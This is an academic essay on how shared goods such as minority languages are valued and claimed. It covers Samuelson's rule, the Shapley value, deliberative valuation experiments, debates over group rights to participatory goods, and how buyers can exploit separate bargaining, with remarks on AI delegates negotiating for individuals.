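Even prices based on honest reports depend on more than the good itself. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) shows this with a household of two. Claude and Dorothy spend a joint income *W* on a public good *Y* and on private goods, *X*<sub>C</sub> for him and *X*<sub>D</sub> for her. Claude's satisfaction is *X*<sub>C</sub>*Y*² and Dorothy's is *X*<sub>D</sub>*Y*, so he cares more about the public good. If every good costs 1 per unit, Samuelson's rule requires that *Y* = 2*X*<sub>C</sub> + *X*<sub>D</sub>. Combining this with the budget, *X*<sub>C</sub> + *X*<sub>D</sub> + *Y* = *W*, gives *Y* = (*W* + *X*<sub>C</sub>)/2.

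If Claude and Dorothy have a combined income of 100 and equal private spending, the right amount of the public good is 60, which leaves 20 for each of them. If Claude has 30 for private spending and Dorothy has 5, the right amount is 65. If he has 10 and she has 35, it is 55. The right amount stays the same however the money is divided only in special cases, such as when people's willingness to pay does not rise with their wealth. Bergstrom says the evidence strongly contradicts that assumption. Similarly, the dollar value of a language would change if its keenest speakers became poorer, even if they loved it as much as before. This is a good reason to distrust the total as a measure of how much the language matters, but every part of the total still comes from an individual.

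### Dividing what nobody can produce alone

Samuelson's rule adds up individual values to get a total, while the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total into individual shares. A member's share is the average amount she adds to the total when she joins the group, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, write this as a formula. For a group of *n* members, the share of member *i* is

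φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*!) × Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is a subgroup without *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is what it can produce alone. The term in square brackets is what *i* adds by joining *S*. The two factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the sum runs over every subgroup without *i*.

Suppose a violinist, a cellist and a pianist play music worth $90 that takes all three of them to play. If any one left, the whole $90 would be lost. Adding up the losses from the three possible departures gives $270 because it counts the same $90 three times, so this total doesn't show that the value can't be divided into individual shares. The Shapley value divides the $90 by averaging what each player adds across the six possible orders of joining. In each order, the last player to arrive adds $90 and the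 other two add nothing. Each player comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 2/6 × $90 = $30.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the Shapley value is the only method that always divides the whole amount and meets three conditions. Players who contribute equally get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. A player's share from two ventures combined is also the sum of their shares from each, a condition called additivity, or linearity in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.

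To see how that condition works, suppose the violinist and the pianist could earn $30 as a duo, while the full trio still earns $90. We can treat the $90 as the sum of a $30 venture that needs only the violinist and the pianist and a $60 venture that needs all three players. Splitting each venture equally gives the violinist and the pianist $35 each, $15 from the first and $20 from the second, and gives the cellist $20. The trio needs the cellist as much as before, but her share is smaller because the other two can now earn $30 without her.

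In the original trio, no player or pair can earn anything without the others. Any division of the $90 that gives nobody a negative amount is therefore stable, meaning no subgroup could do better by leaving. Economists call the set of such divisions the core. It includes $30 each, but also $88 for the violinist and $1 for each of the others, who would get nothing if they left. Equal shares follow only if the players also accept that equal contributors should be paid equally. They might prefer to give more to the player with the most children or the most expensive instrument.

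The players have divided a sum of money that represents the music's value, not the music itself, and a player who leaves does not take a third of the music with her. Her share is also not the price at which the others should let her go. If the pianist left and gave up her $30, the other two would still lose $60 between them.

The example refutes one quick argument for irreducible value, that nobody can have a share in the value of something nobody can produce alone. It does not refute Taylor, because the calculation takes the $90 as given. The formula would assign $30 to each player whether the $90 was ticket money, which comes from what individual listeners were willing to pay, or somehow stood for a good that belonged only to the trio as "us". It therefore cannot show which kind of value it is dividing.

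### Values that depend on other people's values

Samuelson's rule needs a figure from each person, but for many shared goods, people cannot give one until they know what others will do. Patten describes friends who would enjoy a large public festival together but would not bother to go alone. Suppose there are three friends, going costs each of them $30, and the festival is worth $50 to each if they go together and $10 to each alone. If they all go, they get $150 of enjoyment for $90. If each expects the others to stay at home, nobody goes. A delegate that asked one of them what the festival is worth could be told $50 or $10, and would need to record both figures and when each applies. Once it is clear who is going, the values can be added as usual.

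The problem is harder with languages, because a speaker may care about what the others feel as well as what they do. Suppose each of two sisters would pay $1,000 to keep their language in use if the other treasured it, and nothing if the other had stopped caring. The language is worth $2,000 to them if both treasure it and nothing if neither does, and each total is correct given what the sisters care about at the time. In both situations the value is still a sum, as it was for the two friends at dinner, but the sisters cannot work out which situation they should aim for by adding up prices.

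Adding up what people would pay for a shared good can also be misleading when they care about one another. Suppose a bench costs $50 and Ben would pay $40 for it. Ann would never sit on it, but she is fond of Ben and values each dollar of his gain at 50 cents. If Ben got the bench free, his $40 gain would be worth $20 to her. The total is $60, which suggests the bench is worth buying, but Ann and Ben would not both accept any split of the cost. If Ben pays $40, he is no better off, so Ann has no reason to contribute the other $10. If he pays $20, his $20 gain is worth $10 to Ann, but she has to pay the other $30.

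The total was too high because it counted Ben's benefit once for him and again for Ann, but left out her concern about what he would have to pay. Cookson (1996), in *Welfare Economic Dogmas*, notes that several economists regard much of this kind of altruism as double counting. He also thinks a person's own welfare can reasonably include concern for others when her fate is linked to theirs. People's fates are often linked in a small community, so a computer that just added up their delegates' prices could easily get the total wrong.

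### Consumers and citizens

Some values may have no equivalent in money. A father can say how much cheaper a car would have to be for him to accept a dent in it, but he may have no idea how many dollars would make up for never speaking his own language with his daughter. *The importance of deliberation in valuing ecosystem services in developing countries* found that people in the Solomon Islands were unwilling to trade away key benefits of their environment, and that monetary valuation failed there. Refusing on principle to price something sacred is a separate matter. But a value that can't be priced can still belong to one person. If none of a language's speakers can name a sum, a group agent acting for them has no better way to find one.

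Comparing one person's gains with another's is also difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob wants one public good, Sally wants another, and they can afford only one. If welfare just means getting what one prefers, there may be no defensible way to say whose gain would be larger. Comparing how much each would pay gives an answer, but it favours whoever has more money.

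The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that people's most important values for such goods concern what the community ought to do, rather than their own benefit. Suppose a company plans to mine a mountain that Carla will never visit. As a consumer, she would lose nothing and might accept the mine for a few dollars, but as a citizen she may think the community ought to leave the mountain alone. Sagoff calls such views "citizen values". Adding up payments is a strange way to combine them. Nobody would decide a murder trial by asking each juror how much an acquittal was worth to her, because jurors are there to judge whether the defendant is guilty, and a rich juror's judgement should not count for more.

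According to Cookson, Sagoff presents welfare economists with a dilemma. If they include citizen values in their totals, they can no longer say that a higher total means people are better off. If they leave those values out, they ignore what matters most in environmental policy. Cookson would leave them out. In his view, welfare economics measures welfare to inform political decisions, and people should argue about their other values openly rather than hide them in a total. He admits that this is hard to do in practice, because surveys cannot separate welfare from other values in a person's answer.

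Cookson's reply defends the method by limiting its scope. The limit matters for AI delegates because one that told the mining company Carla's price would have reported her preferences as a consumer but left out her judgement as a citizen. A vote of the kind Krier proposes for matters that touch a community's values could remedy this. Carla's judgement is her own and is about the mountain, so it doesn't support the idea that the mountain's value belongs to the group.

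Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, offers another criticism of using preferences as a guide. She considers a state that funds goods only some citizens want, such as the humanities or a minority language, in proportion to the number of people who want each. This can leave a small group with too little to provide its good at all, even though the division looks fair. If the state spends $100 a head and a language needs $1 million a year for its schools and broadcasts, a community of 2,000 speakers gets $200,000, which may do nothing to save the language. But if small groups get more than their share, taxpayers might have to fund any expensive hobby, such as counting blades of grass.

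Ferdman concludes that the state should also consider whether a good is valuable in itself. But she explains this value in terms of what helps people flourish, such as knowledge, achievement and loving relationships. A value individualist can agree, since these things improve individual lives. Her argument shows that preferences are a poor measure of what is good for people, but it does not settle whether anything is good for a group beyond what is good for its members.

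### Comparing private answers with group answers

An experiment might detect whether a group can find value in a good that its members miss when they answer separately. Several researchers have asked people for their own valuations, let them talk, and compared the results. Most of this work concerns ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as flood protection or fishing. Chen (2024) notes that some researchers doubt that adding up separately measured preferences can represent the value of such services, especially collective or public ones.

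Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, studied proposed marine protected areas around the United Kingdom. They surveyed 1,683 divers and sea anglers online, then held 11 workshops with 130 people, 95 of whom had taken the survey. The survey described four imaginary sites and asked respondents what one-off donation, up to £40, they would make to protect each one.

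Each workshop lasted about four hours. Participants first discussed information about marine life, then gave new individual valuations, and then agreed or voted on a "fair price" as a group. Next they told stories about places they loved and picked the principles that mattered most to them from a list of 56 that included freedom and family security. After that they valued a new set of sites, again individually and then as a group.

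The group values were significantly lower than the survey values, and the individual values given in the workshops fell in between. The group values also corresponded more closely to how much people said the sites contributed to their well-being. Participants were more confident in the workshop values and thought that decision-makers should use them.

This is evidence that discussion can improve valuations, but the comparison between individuals and groups has a serious weakness. The survey asked what a person would give, while the groups discussed what donation would be fair to ask of divers and anglers in general. Someone happy to give £20 herself could think £10 a fair amount to ask of people with less money. She would then give a lower figure in the group without having changed her mind. The researchers also had each person record her own vote when a group did not reach consensus, so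 many of the "group" figures were individual judgements about a shared question. If discussion had revealed a benefit to the group beyond the benefits to its members, one might have expected the figures to rise.

*Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation* (Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2017) used a design better suited to the question, recording each participant's preferences before and after a structured discussion and trying several rules for combining them. In five of the seven groups, none of these rules predicted the group's consensus from its members' preferences before the discussion. But rules based on broad agreement about the overall ranking could reconstruct the consensus from members' preferences after the discussion. Most participants did not believe their preferences had changed much.

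The answers members gave after the discussion suggest that they had changed their minds. A researcher who had only their earlier preferences might have drawn a more complicated conclusion, that the groups valued something their members did not. The members may have been persuaded by good arguments or may have gone along with their neighbours, and the comparison cannot show which. Either way, the group's answer could be worked out from the individual answers, provided that someone collected them after the discussion.

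Sy, Figuières and colleagues (2022), in *Valuation of ecosystem services and social choice*, tested whether the method of combining preferences makes a difference. They invited residents near Montpellier, in southern France, to assess 20 services provided by coastal lagoons. Everyone heard expert lectures and filled in a questionnaire alone before the groups discussed the services and tried to agree on a ranking. The analysis covers 31 of the 42 people who came, in six groups of four to six. The researchers left out two other groups that did not reach agreement.

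The researchers used two methods, each before and after discussion. In one, participants ranked the six services they thought most important, and the ranks determined each service's score. In the other, called majority judgement, they graded every service from "high priority" to "not a priority", and the median grade decided its position. The researchers then checked how many of each group's six final choices had changed rank. Between two and six had moved under the ranking method, and between none and four under majority judgement. The apparent effect of discussion therefore depended partly on the counting method. The researchers did not ask for individual preferences again afterwards, so their study cannot show whether a group's new ranking differed from what its members had come to think.

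A group can also negotiate what society as a whole should pay, instead of each member reporting what they would pay. In *Deliberative Democratic Monetary Valuation to implement the Ecosystem Approach*, a single group of residents and representatives of local interests did this over three workshops. The negotiated figure may be a better basis for policy than the sum of what individuals would pay, but the two measure different things, so a gap between them would not show that the group holds a value its members lack.

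*The Deliberative Value Formation model* (Kenter, Reed and Fazey, 2016) offers an explanation that fits these results. People have fairly stable general principles, such as honesty or harmony with nature, but often have not worked out what those principles imply for an unfamiliar choice. Discussion helps them do so, gives them facts, and lets them hear why others disagree. It can go wrong when people say what they think others want to hear, or when powerful participants dominate. On this account, the group helps form values that its members then hold.

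None of these experiments therefore shows that a good has irreducible value. They could hardly rule it out either, since Taylor could say that discussion helped people recognise a good they have only together. But they do give a reason to doubt the prices people state alone. An AI delegate that interviewed its person in private might accurately record a figure that she would abandon after talking with her neighbours, and adding up a thousand such figures would not correct the mistake. Individual delegates could take account of what discussion changes if they interviewed people after the neighbours had met.

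## Whether only a group can hold a claim to a shared good

Suppose a government plans to close the last school that teaches in a minority language. Nobody can bargain over the school unless somebody has a claim to it that the government has a duty to respect. That claim might belong to each parent, to all the speakers together, or to the language community as a body distinct from its members. If no parent has a claim of her own, her AI delegate has nothing to trade, however well it knows what the school is worth to her. Philosophers of law treat who holds the claim as a question about rights, meaning claims that impose duties on others.

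### How an interest becomes a right

Most of the philosophers who disagree about rights to shared goods start from the interest theory of rights, on which a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. Her interest in not being tortured meets this test. Being loved may matter just as much to her, but a duty to love her would usually be too burdensome or impossible to impose, as Marmor points out in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (2001). On the rival choice theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so only beings that can choose have rights. A trade union could then have rights as a group, but the scattered speakers of a language could not, because they cannot make decisions together. The interest theory does not rule out rights for such a group, since people can share an interest without being organised.

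Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of a collective right in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view a group has such a right when three conditions hold:

1. The interests of human beings justify putting someone under a duty.
2. The people concerned share a public good as members of a group, and they have a right to it because they benefit from it as members.
3. No single member's interest in the good would justify the duty by itself.

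Peter Jones's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety does not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians might, in which case they would have a right together that none of them has alone. The number of people matters here, much as it does in Samuelson's rule for public goods, and Raz thinks a larger group can have a stronger right. It is hard to believe that a state deciding whether to print its forms in a language should ignore how many people speak it. Still, some philosophers dislike making rights depend on numbers, because rights are supposed to protect people from being outnumbered.

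A pedestrian can use a walkway alone, and it protects her whether or not it protects anyone else. So people can have a collective right to a good that is not participatory, and the right can be based entirely on what each of them would gain.

### Réaume's argument

Denise Réaume wanted to identify goods that only a group could have a right to. A good does not qualify just because it is public. A factory that fouls clean air, for example, arguably violates each resident's own right to breathe it. She thought participatory goods were more promising, because one person's enjoyment of them depends on other people's. She argued that if anyone has a right to such a good, it must be a group. She meant a right to the good itself, such as a right that an orchestra play as an orchestra, rather than a violinist's individual right not to be kept out of it.

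Réaume's argument has a moral form and a voluntary form. For the moral form, suppose Ana wants to speak her grandparents' language in a town where most people who know it now use English. She can enjoy speaking it only if someone answers her in it. A right to that enjoyment would therefore oblige some of her neighbours to talk to her in a language they have chosen not to use, and one person's interest is not enough to justify that duty.

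On the voluntary form, a duty could not produce the good anyway. A cultured society needs people who take a genuine interest in the arts, and Réaume thinks nobody can be obliged to take such an interest, because that would mean compelling "that which cannot be compelled". If nobody can owe Ana willing participation, she cannot have a right to it.

Jeremy Waldron reached a similar conclusion in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), when people had begun to claim peace, economic development and a healthy environment as human rights. He argued that a communal good, such as the conviviality of a party, is valuable to the members of a group taken together, so its value to any one of them cannot be the basis for a right. Marmor replies that Waldron confuses a property with the good that comes from it. Conviviality is a property of the party, not of any single guest, but it is the guests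 who benefit from it. Waldron's argument therefore depends on the claim about value that Taylor needed and did not establish, while Réaume's avoids that claim because it concerns what people can owe one another.

### Morauta's counterexamples

Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, argues that individuals can have rights to participatory goods. He begins with the moral argument. A right must serve an interest of the person who has it, but other people's interests can help to justify it. A parent caring for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government partly because the support is good for the child, and the parent's interest alone might not have been enough. So Ana may have a right even if her own interest is too weak to justify one, since other people may also benefit if the neighbours speak to her.

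To rescue the moral argument, Réaume's defenders would have to say that no combination of interests could ever justify a duty to take part in a shared activity. Morauta agrees with them about languages, and doubts that anyone has a right to make others speak her language. But he sees no reason in principle why the same should be true of every participatory good. Whether such a duty is justified depends on how much people need the good and how much the duty would demand of others.

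Morauta answers the voluntary argument with the example of a reluctant musician. Stephen plays the trumpet in a jazz trio that has scheduled an improvisation session for the evening. He is exhausted and would have to play a borrowed trumpet, and he goes only because he has obligations to the other players and to his record label. The three still respond to one another and borrow one another's ideas as they always do, and together they create a new piece of music, which is a participatory good. In circumstances like these, another member of the trio could have a right that Stephen play. Morauta calls a right that the shared activity take place an "actualization right". He suggests that a choir concert, a village ceremony and children's weekly telephone call to their grandparents also survive some reluctance.

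The story shows that participation need not always be willing, but it does not help Ana much. Stephen's duty comes from commitments to particular people. The grandchildren may have promised nothing, but they have a special relationship with the people they telephone. Ana's neighbours have made no commitment to her and may barely know her. Actualization rights are therefore most plausible in small groups whose members already owe one another something, and least plausible in a large population that merely shares a language.

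Morauta also notes that the voluntary argument applies equally to groups. If nobody can have a duty to take part willingly, nobody can owe that duty to a group either. If Ana can't have a right that teenagers chat happily in the language, neither can a language association. Where willingness is essential to an activity, as it may be in friendship, the argument rules out both group and individual rights to it, so it gives no reason to prefer a group as the claimant.

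Morauta's other counterexample is a "conditional right", a right to take part in an activity if enough other people choose to. Suppose two warehouse employees share a native language. Each has a right to speak it with the other during breaks if the other wants to, and a manager who forbade it would wrong them both. Neither has a right to the other's participation. Someone might object that this is only a right to take part, not a right to the good. Morauta compares it to the right to marry, which people call a right to marry even though it obliges nobody to accept a proposal.

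Conditional rights are common and easy to justify, but they protect people only from interference. The last fluent speaker of a language keeps her conditional right to speak it after everyone else who spoke it has died or switched to English. The language is gone even though nobody has violated her right. Participatory goods usually suffer because people withdraw, so Morauta has shown that individuals have rights to such goods, but not that those rights can keep the goods in existence.

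Jones thinks equality explains why it seems so natural to give the stronger right to the group. If only one man in a nation had a right that the nation govern itself, his compatriots would live under self-government because he was entitled to it and they were not. The logic of rights allows this, but almost everyone would find it unacceptable, because people of equal standing should not have such unequal control over one another's lives. That is a good reason for members to share the right equally, but they can do so without the group, as a separate party, holding it for them.

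### How many people a good needs

In *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Goemans (2018) tries to settle the dispute by examining how people produce participatory goods. He distinguishes threshold actions, which are necessary to produce the good, from surplus actions, which are not. Suppose a choir needs 20 voices to perform a mass and has 30 members. The first 20 people to turn up perform threshold actions, and the other 10 perform surplus actions that make the performance fuller. Goemans concludes that Réaume is right about threshold actions and Morauta about surplus ones. On this view, no individual's interest could give her a right to what the threshold actions produce, but individuals can have rights concerning what the surplus actions add.

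The distinction explains why both philosophers have convincing examples, although in practice it may be hard to tell which kind of action each person's is. If a choir needs 20 singers and only 20 come, each is necessary, but if 21 come, any one of them could go home, though no two could. Among thousands of speakers of a language, hardly anyone's conversation is necessary by itself, though the language needs a great many of them.

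Goemans would give rights to groups as well as individuals, and would let groups sue. He has in mind especially minority languages whose speakers live among the majority. A court might find that no individual speaker had suffered enough to bring a case, even if closing every minority-language school and radio station threatened the language as a whole. Letting groups sue would solve this problem, but a legal system can let an association sue without deciding whether it has interests of its own.

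### What outsiders can owe

Réaume accepts that making people speak a language would burden them too much, and the group rights she proposes are rights against outsiders. They require the majority not to interfere with a minority's language, and perhaps to provide schools and public services in it. Adina Preda argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that the move to these rights is illicit, because the argument that only groups can have rights to participatory goods depends on the good being the activity itself. A government can pay for teachers without taking part in the activity, so its duty concerns money, and individuals can have rights to a share of money.

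This objection matters a great deal for bargaining because an outsider can offer little besides land, money, buildings and a promise not to interfere. A mining company cannot take part in a ceremony on the community's behalf, but it can keep its trucks off the road that day. Even when a participatory good like the ceremony is at stake, the company and the community will mostly bargain over things that are not participatory.

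Marmor agrees that a minority's claim against the state is a claim to the conditions in which its culture can flourish. Marmor objects to a right to the culture itself because a culture depends on people who share certain values, so the right would put others under a duty to value what they do not. Marmor does not think such a duty is impossible, since parents may have a duty to love their children, but argues that a society that respects people's freedom should let them decide what to value. The same objection applies to claims by groups as well as individuals, and Marmor denies that a cultural group has a right to make its members preserve the culture.

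On this account, an individual can have a right to a fair share of a common good once it exists, and sometimes a right not to be excluded from it. Political power exists only within a community, so nobody has a right to it as such, but where it exists each citizen may have a right to an equal share. Marmor understands the right to democracy in this way. If no community in a country still lives within Yiddish culture, nobody there has a right to have others revive it.

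Marmor is more convincing about solidarity than about language. People who feel nothing for one another have no solidarity, whatever they do. But a child who resents her grammar lessons can learn a language well enough to keep it alive, just as Stephen could play well without wanting to be there. A duty to act is easier to defend than a duty to value, and Marmor allows that people may have duties to do things that promote a culture. It is also unclear what a share of a language would be, since every speaker can have all of it. The idea of a share fits scarce things, such as school places, broadcasting hours and votes.

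The same difference between creating a good and protecting an existing one arises in Collins's *A Human Right to Relationships?*. Someone whom nobody likes has a strong interest in having a friend, but it is implausible that any particular person has a duty to become one. Collins therefore assigns the main right to people who are already close, who hold it as a group, and argues that others must respect and protect their relationship. A friendless person has only a right that other people think carefully about whom they are inclined to be close to. Making the group the claimant avoids the implausible duty, but only because the group already has the good.

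### "Theirs" and "its"

Jones separates two things philosophers may mean by group rights. Members hold a collective claim jointly, so it is "theirs". A corporate claim belongs to the group as a single entity with its own moral standing, so it is "its". Two sisters who inherit a house own it jointly, and nobody else owns it. If they transfer the house to a company, the company owns it and will still own it after both sisters have sold their shares.

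Individuals can hold a claim to a good that they can only enjoy together. Ana cannot have a conversation alone, but her life still goes worse without conversation, so the interest in it is hers. The same is true of everyone she might talk to. To conclude that the interest must belong to a group is to confuse the person who has an interest with what she has an interest in. The individuals' interests can together justify a duty, as the pedestrians' did, and their own moral standing is enough to make them the people to whom the government owes it.

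The two kinds of claim differ in what they allow a group to do to its members. People cannot have rights against themselves, so a claim that all the speakers hold jointly cannot be a claim against any of them. It gives them no power to stop Ana's neighbours from using English. A corporate claim could give the community that power, which is why many people fear group rights. In *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, Waldron (2002) came to regard it as settled that group rights are logically possible and turned to the practical consequences of recognising them.

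Preda doubts that joint claims are a stable middle position between individual and corporate rights. When several people lift a heavy wardrobe together, each person's effort is necessary. If every cyclist in a city were necessary in this way to a joint right to cycle paths, the right would vanish as soon as one of them sold her bicycle. If the cyclists are not all necessary, Preda thinks they more plausibly have many individual rights, such as rights to a share of the city's resources. A genuine group right would require an interest that belongs to the group, and so a corporate claimant.

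This takes the comparison with lifting too strictly. Ten people can carry a wardrobe together even if eight could manage it, and they go on carrying it together when one lets go. A joint claim could likewise survive small changes in membership. Replacing it with individual shares also changes what people are entitled to. In the earlier example, 2,000 speakers' equal shares of public funding came to only a fifth of what their language needed. If each speaker has a right only to her share, nobody has a right to an adequate school system, so any right to one would have to be more than the separate shares combined. Preda could accept that a community this small has no such right, but anyone who thinks it does has a reason to keep the idea of a joint claim.

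### Groups that outlast their members

Some interests do seem to belong to a group first and to its members only afterwards. A football club that wants to win has an interest in dropping a player who is out of form. The player shares that interest as a member of the club, though he would personally rather play. Newman (2012), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, finds a similar interest in minority-language schooling and calls it primarily collective. When a community gains control of its schools, few members benefit directly and many have more work, but over a long period the change helps the community to flourish, which improves the members' lives.

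He also argues that joint claims cannot account for groups that stay the same while their members change. A mere set of people becomes a different set whenever somebody joins or leaves, but a hockey team can replace all its players over ten years and still be the same team. If the present speakers of a language hold a claim jointly, then strictly every birth or death replaces the old claimant with a new one. This is awkward for claims with a history. People usually think of a nation's title to its territory as belonging to one nation throughout, not as something each generation inherits from the one before.

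Jones replies that linguistic and religious groups have shifting and indistinct memberships, so we may have to get used to claimants whose composition keeps changing. It makes little practical difference as long as the newcomers want much the same things. If 300 of a town's 900 speakers have arrived or been born since the school opened, the claim to the school can have the same content as before. The reply is weaker when the present members no longer want what earlier ones fought for, since only an enduring group could then have a claim that differs from theirs. (What the dead and the unborn can claim is a question about continuity.)

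The schooling example does not prove that the interest is irreducible either. Much of the benefit will go to people who are children now or not yet born, and they are individuals too. This would not trouble Newman much, because he denies that a group's interests matter apart from people's lives. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović had defended group rights by arguing that groups have inherent value, apart from what they do for their members. Newman thinks this argument is unnecessary and may put people off recognising such rights. In his account, a group may make demands on its members only if those demands serve the members' interests.

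Raz takes a similar view in *Rights and Politics*. He holds that a group's interest is the immediate reason for its right, but that this interest deserves protection only because protecting it serves individuals. He compares this with the rights of judges, which exist for the sake of the office and ultimately for the community it serves. A value individualist could therefore accept a corporate claim as a useful arrangement, although Hartney, who is one, rejects moral rights for groups. Corporate claims and collective values are separate matters, and neither implies the other.

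The person who exercises a claim may not be the one who holds it. Newman describes a member of the Yupik community in Alaska who is allowed to fish a river at certain times simply as an Alaskan, and at other times because fishing there makes the community's life go better. She may fish alone in both cases. If a power company offered her money to stop fishing, her AI delegate could negotiate over her permission as an Alaskan, but it would presumably have no authority to give up the community's right.

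### When the claimant has to be the group

The argument from collective good to group bargainer moves from the value of a good to a claim that no member holds separately. For a language, that step holds only in part. Each speaker has her own claim to use the language with anyone willing, and perhaps a claim to a fair share of public support. She has no claim by herself to things that make sense only for many people, such as the school. If anyone has that claim, the speakers can hold it jointly. A developer who wanted the site could not buy the school from the parents one at a time, because no parent would have a claim to the whole school that she could sell. But once the speakers had agreed together, nobody else would need to consent, so the next step, from a collective claim to a group agent, would need some other support. The same is true of friendships and choirs, where the claimants are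 the friends or the singers.

The next step is stronger for lasting, organised bodies, such as a church that owns a shrine or a people with a treaty. Their claim may be corporate, meaning that the body itself holds it. In that case, a company that paid every parishioner for consent would still have no agreement with the church, just as paying a firm's shareholders one by one does not buy its factory. The claim is corporate because of how the group is organised, not because of the kind of good at stake, so a football club can have a corporate claim even to its car park.

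## How members can lose a shared good by bargaining separately

Suppose a language has ten speakers left, and each of them gains 2 for every other speaker who stays. If all ten stay, the language is worth 18 to each speaker and 180 in total. All of this value belongs to the individual speakers, so a value individualist such as Hartney could accept every figure. Yet the ten can lose the language to a buyer who gains far less than 180 from its disappearance.

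### Paying for half of the loss

Suppose a company would gain 120 if the language fell out of use, because it could then run its local plant entirely in English. It publicly offers each speaker money to leave, either by moving away or by switching to English for good. It offers 18 to Ada, 16 to Boris, 14 to Clara, and so on down to 0 for the tenth speaker.

Ada has no reason to refuse, because the language can never be worth more than 18 to her and will be worth less if anyone else leaves. An extra penny would remove any hesitation. Boris can see that Ada will accept, which leaves him at most eight people to talk to, so 16 is enough for him. The same reasoning applies to each speaker in turn, down to the tenth, who has nobody left to talk to and gives up nothing by switching. The company pays 90 in total and keeps 30, while the speakers end up with 90 instead of 180.

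Each departure costs the remaining speakers as much as it costs the person who leaves, but the company pays only the person who leaves.

| Speaker who leaves | Others still speaking | Payment | Unpaid loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Third | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Fourth to ninth | 6 down to 1 | 42 | 42 |
| Tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 90 | 90 |

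Counting pairs gives the same result. Ten speakers form 45 pairs, and being able to talk is worth 2 to each person in a pair. The company pays 2 to whichever of them leaves first and nothing to the other, who by then has no one left in the pair to talk to. It therefore pays half the value it destroys, whether there are ten speakers or a thousand.

The speakers lose the language because they sell separately, not because anyone misjudges its value. An AI delegate that asked Ada for her minimum price while everyone was still speaking the language would correctly report 18, and the ten delegates' reports would add up to 180. If the delegates quoted one price for the whole group, as Krier suggests for residents near a factory, the company could not afford it. A pact to sell together or not at all would prevent the loss, if the speakers could make one that everyone kept.

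The company may be able to spend less than 90. If each speaker expects the other nine to leave, staying is worth nothing to her, so she will accept a penny. All ten then leave, as expected, and the language ends for a total of ten pennies. If each speaker instead expects the others to stay, they all refuse the penny and stay, again as expected. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own decision. A rumour that people are leaving might be enough to move the speakers from staying to leaving.

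### How a buyer gains by making refusal worse

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) gave a general account of bargains like this one, in which a buyer makes offers to many others and what each of them ends up with depends on which offers the rest accept. Economists had already studied particular cases, such as company takeovers, patent licences and insurance. Segal showed that when the offers are public and separate, the buyer's profit equals everyone's total gain, including the buyer's, minus the sum of what the others could each get by refusing. The buyer therefore has a reason to make refusal less attractive, even if this shrinks the total.

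In the language example, the total is 180 if everyone stays. Each speaker can get 18 by refusing, so the company's profit is 180 − 180 = 0. If everyone leaves, the total is only 120, but a speaker who refused alone would get nothing, so the company's profit is 120 − 0 = 120. Segal found that people make too many deals whenever each deal harms those who stay out, and too few whenever it helps them. For example, when a better manager buys up a firm, shareholders who keep their shares gain from the takeover, so each would rather let the others sell.

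This calculation assumes that the company can steer the speakers to the outcome it likes best. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens if a buyer cannot steer people this way, or has to offer everyone the same terms. Both restrictions reduce trade when people become more willing to trade as others trade. That condition holds here, because the speakers become more willing to leave as others leave. If the company had to make one offer to all ten, and they trusted one another to refuse anything that left them worse off together, it would have to offer 18 each, or 180 in total, so it would give up. A rule of equal offers would therefore protect speakers who trust one another, but not speakers who expect the worst.

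The company may not know how far the speakers trust one another when it decides what to offer. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves that in a large class of such problems, ranked offers like those from 18 down to 0 are the buyer's best choice under a wide range of assumptions about how people respond, all of them pessimistic for the buyer. The least pessimistic is that people settle on the outcome with the highest "potential", a number that changes in step with each person's own incentive to switch. For the ten speakers, the potential is the sum of the payments they accept, plus 2 for every pair who can still talk. It is 90 if everyone stays and equals the total payment if everyone leaves, so the company again has to pay about 90 to get everyone to leave.

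Chan also works out whom a buyer should approach first when people differ. In a network, the buyer should start with those who value the shared good least relative to how much they matter to others. Suppose a shopkeeper gets 1 from talking to her neighbour in the language, while he gets 5 from talking to her. If the company starts with him, it pays 5. If it starts with her, it pays her 1 and him nothing, because he then has nobody to talk to. A language could therefore be lost cheaply if the people everyone likes talking to care least about it.

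A buyer can do even better if it can make each person's deal depend on how the others answer. Segal finds that it will then choose the outcome with the highest total value, which here is the language's survival. But the company could announce that if any speaker refuses to pay it a little under 18, it will pay the other nine to leave. Each speaker would then pay, and the company would collect almost 180 for leaving the language alone. Segal doubts that such a scheme would work with many people, because it relies on every answer being decisive. If a few replies go astray, one refusal in a large group changes almost nothing, and the inefficient outcomes return.

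### Whether coordination is enough

The cheapest version of the buyer's tactic relies on speakers expecting the worst of one another, but Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, find that the buyer wins even in a model that rules out coordination failures. In their model, as with the speakers, people who have not signed a contract do better the more others remain unsigned. If the buyer can approach each person only once, it first makes good offers to several people at the same time, then approaches the rest one by one with offers close to the worst that any of them could get by refusing. If it can return to people who have refused, they can sometimes delay it, but they eventually give in.

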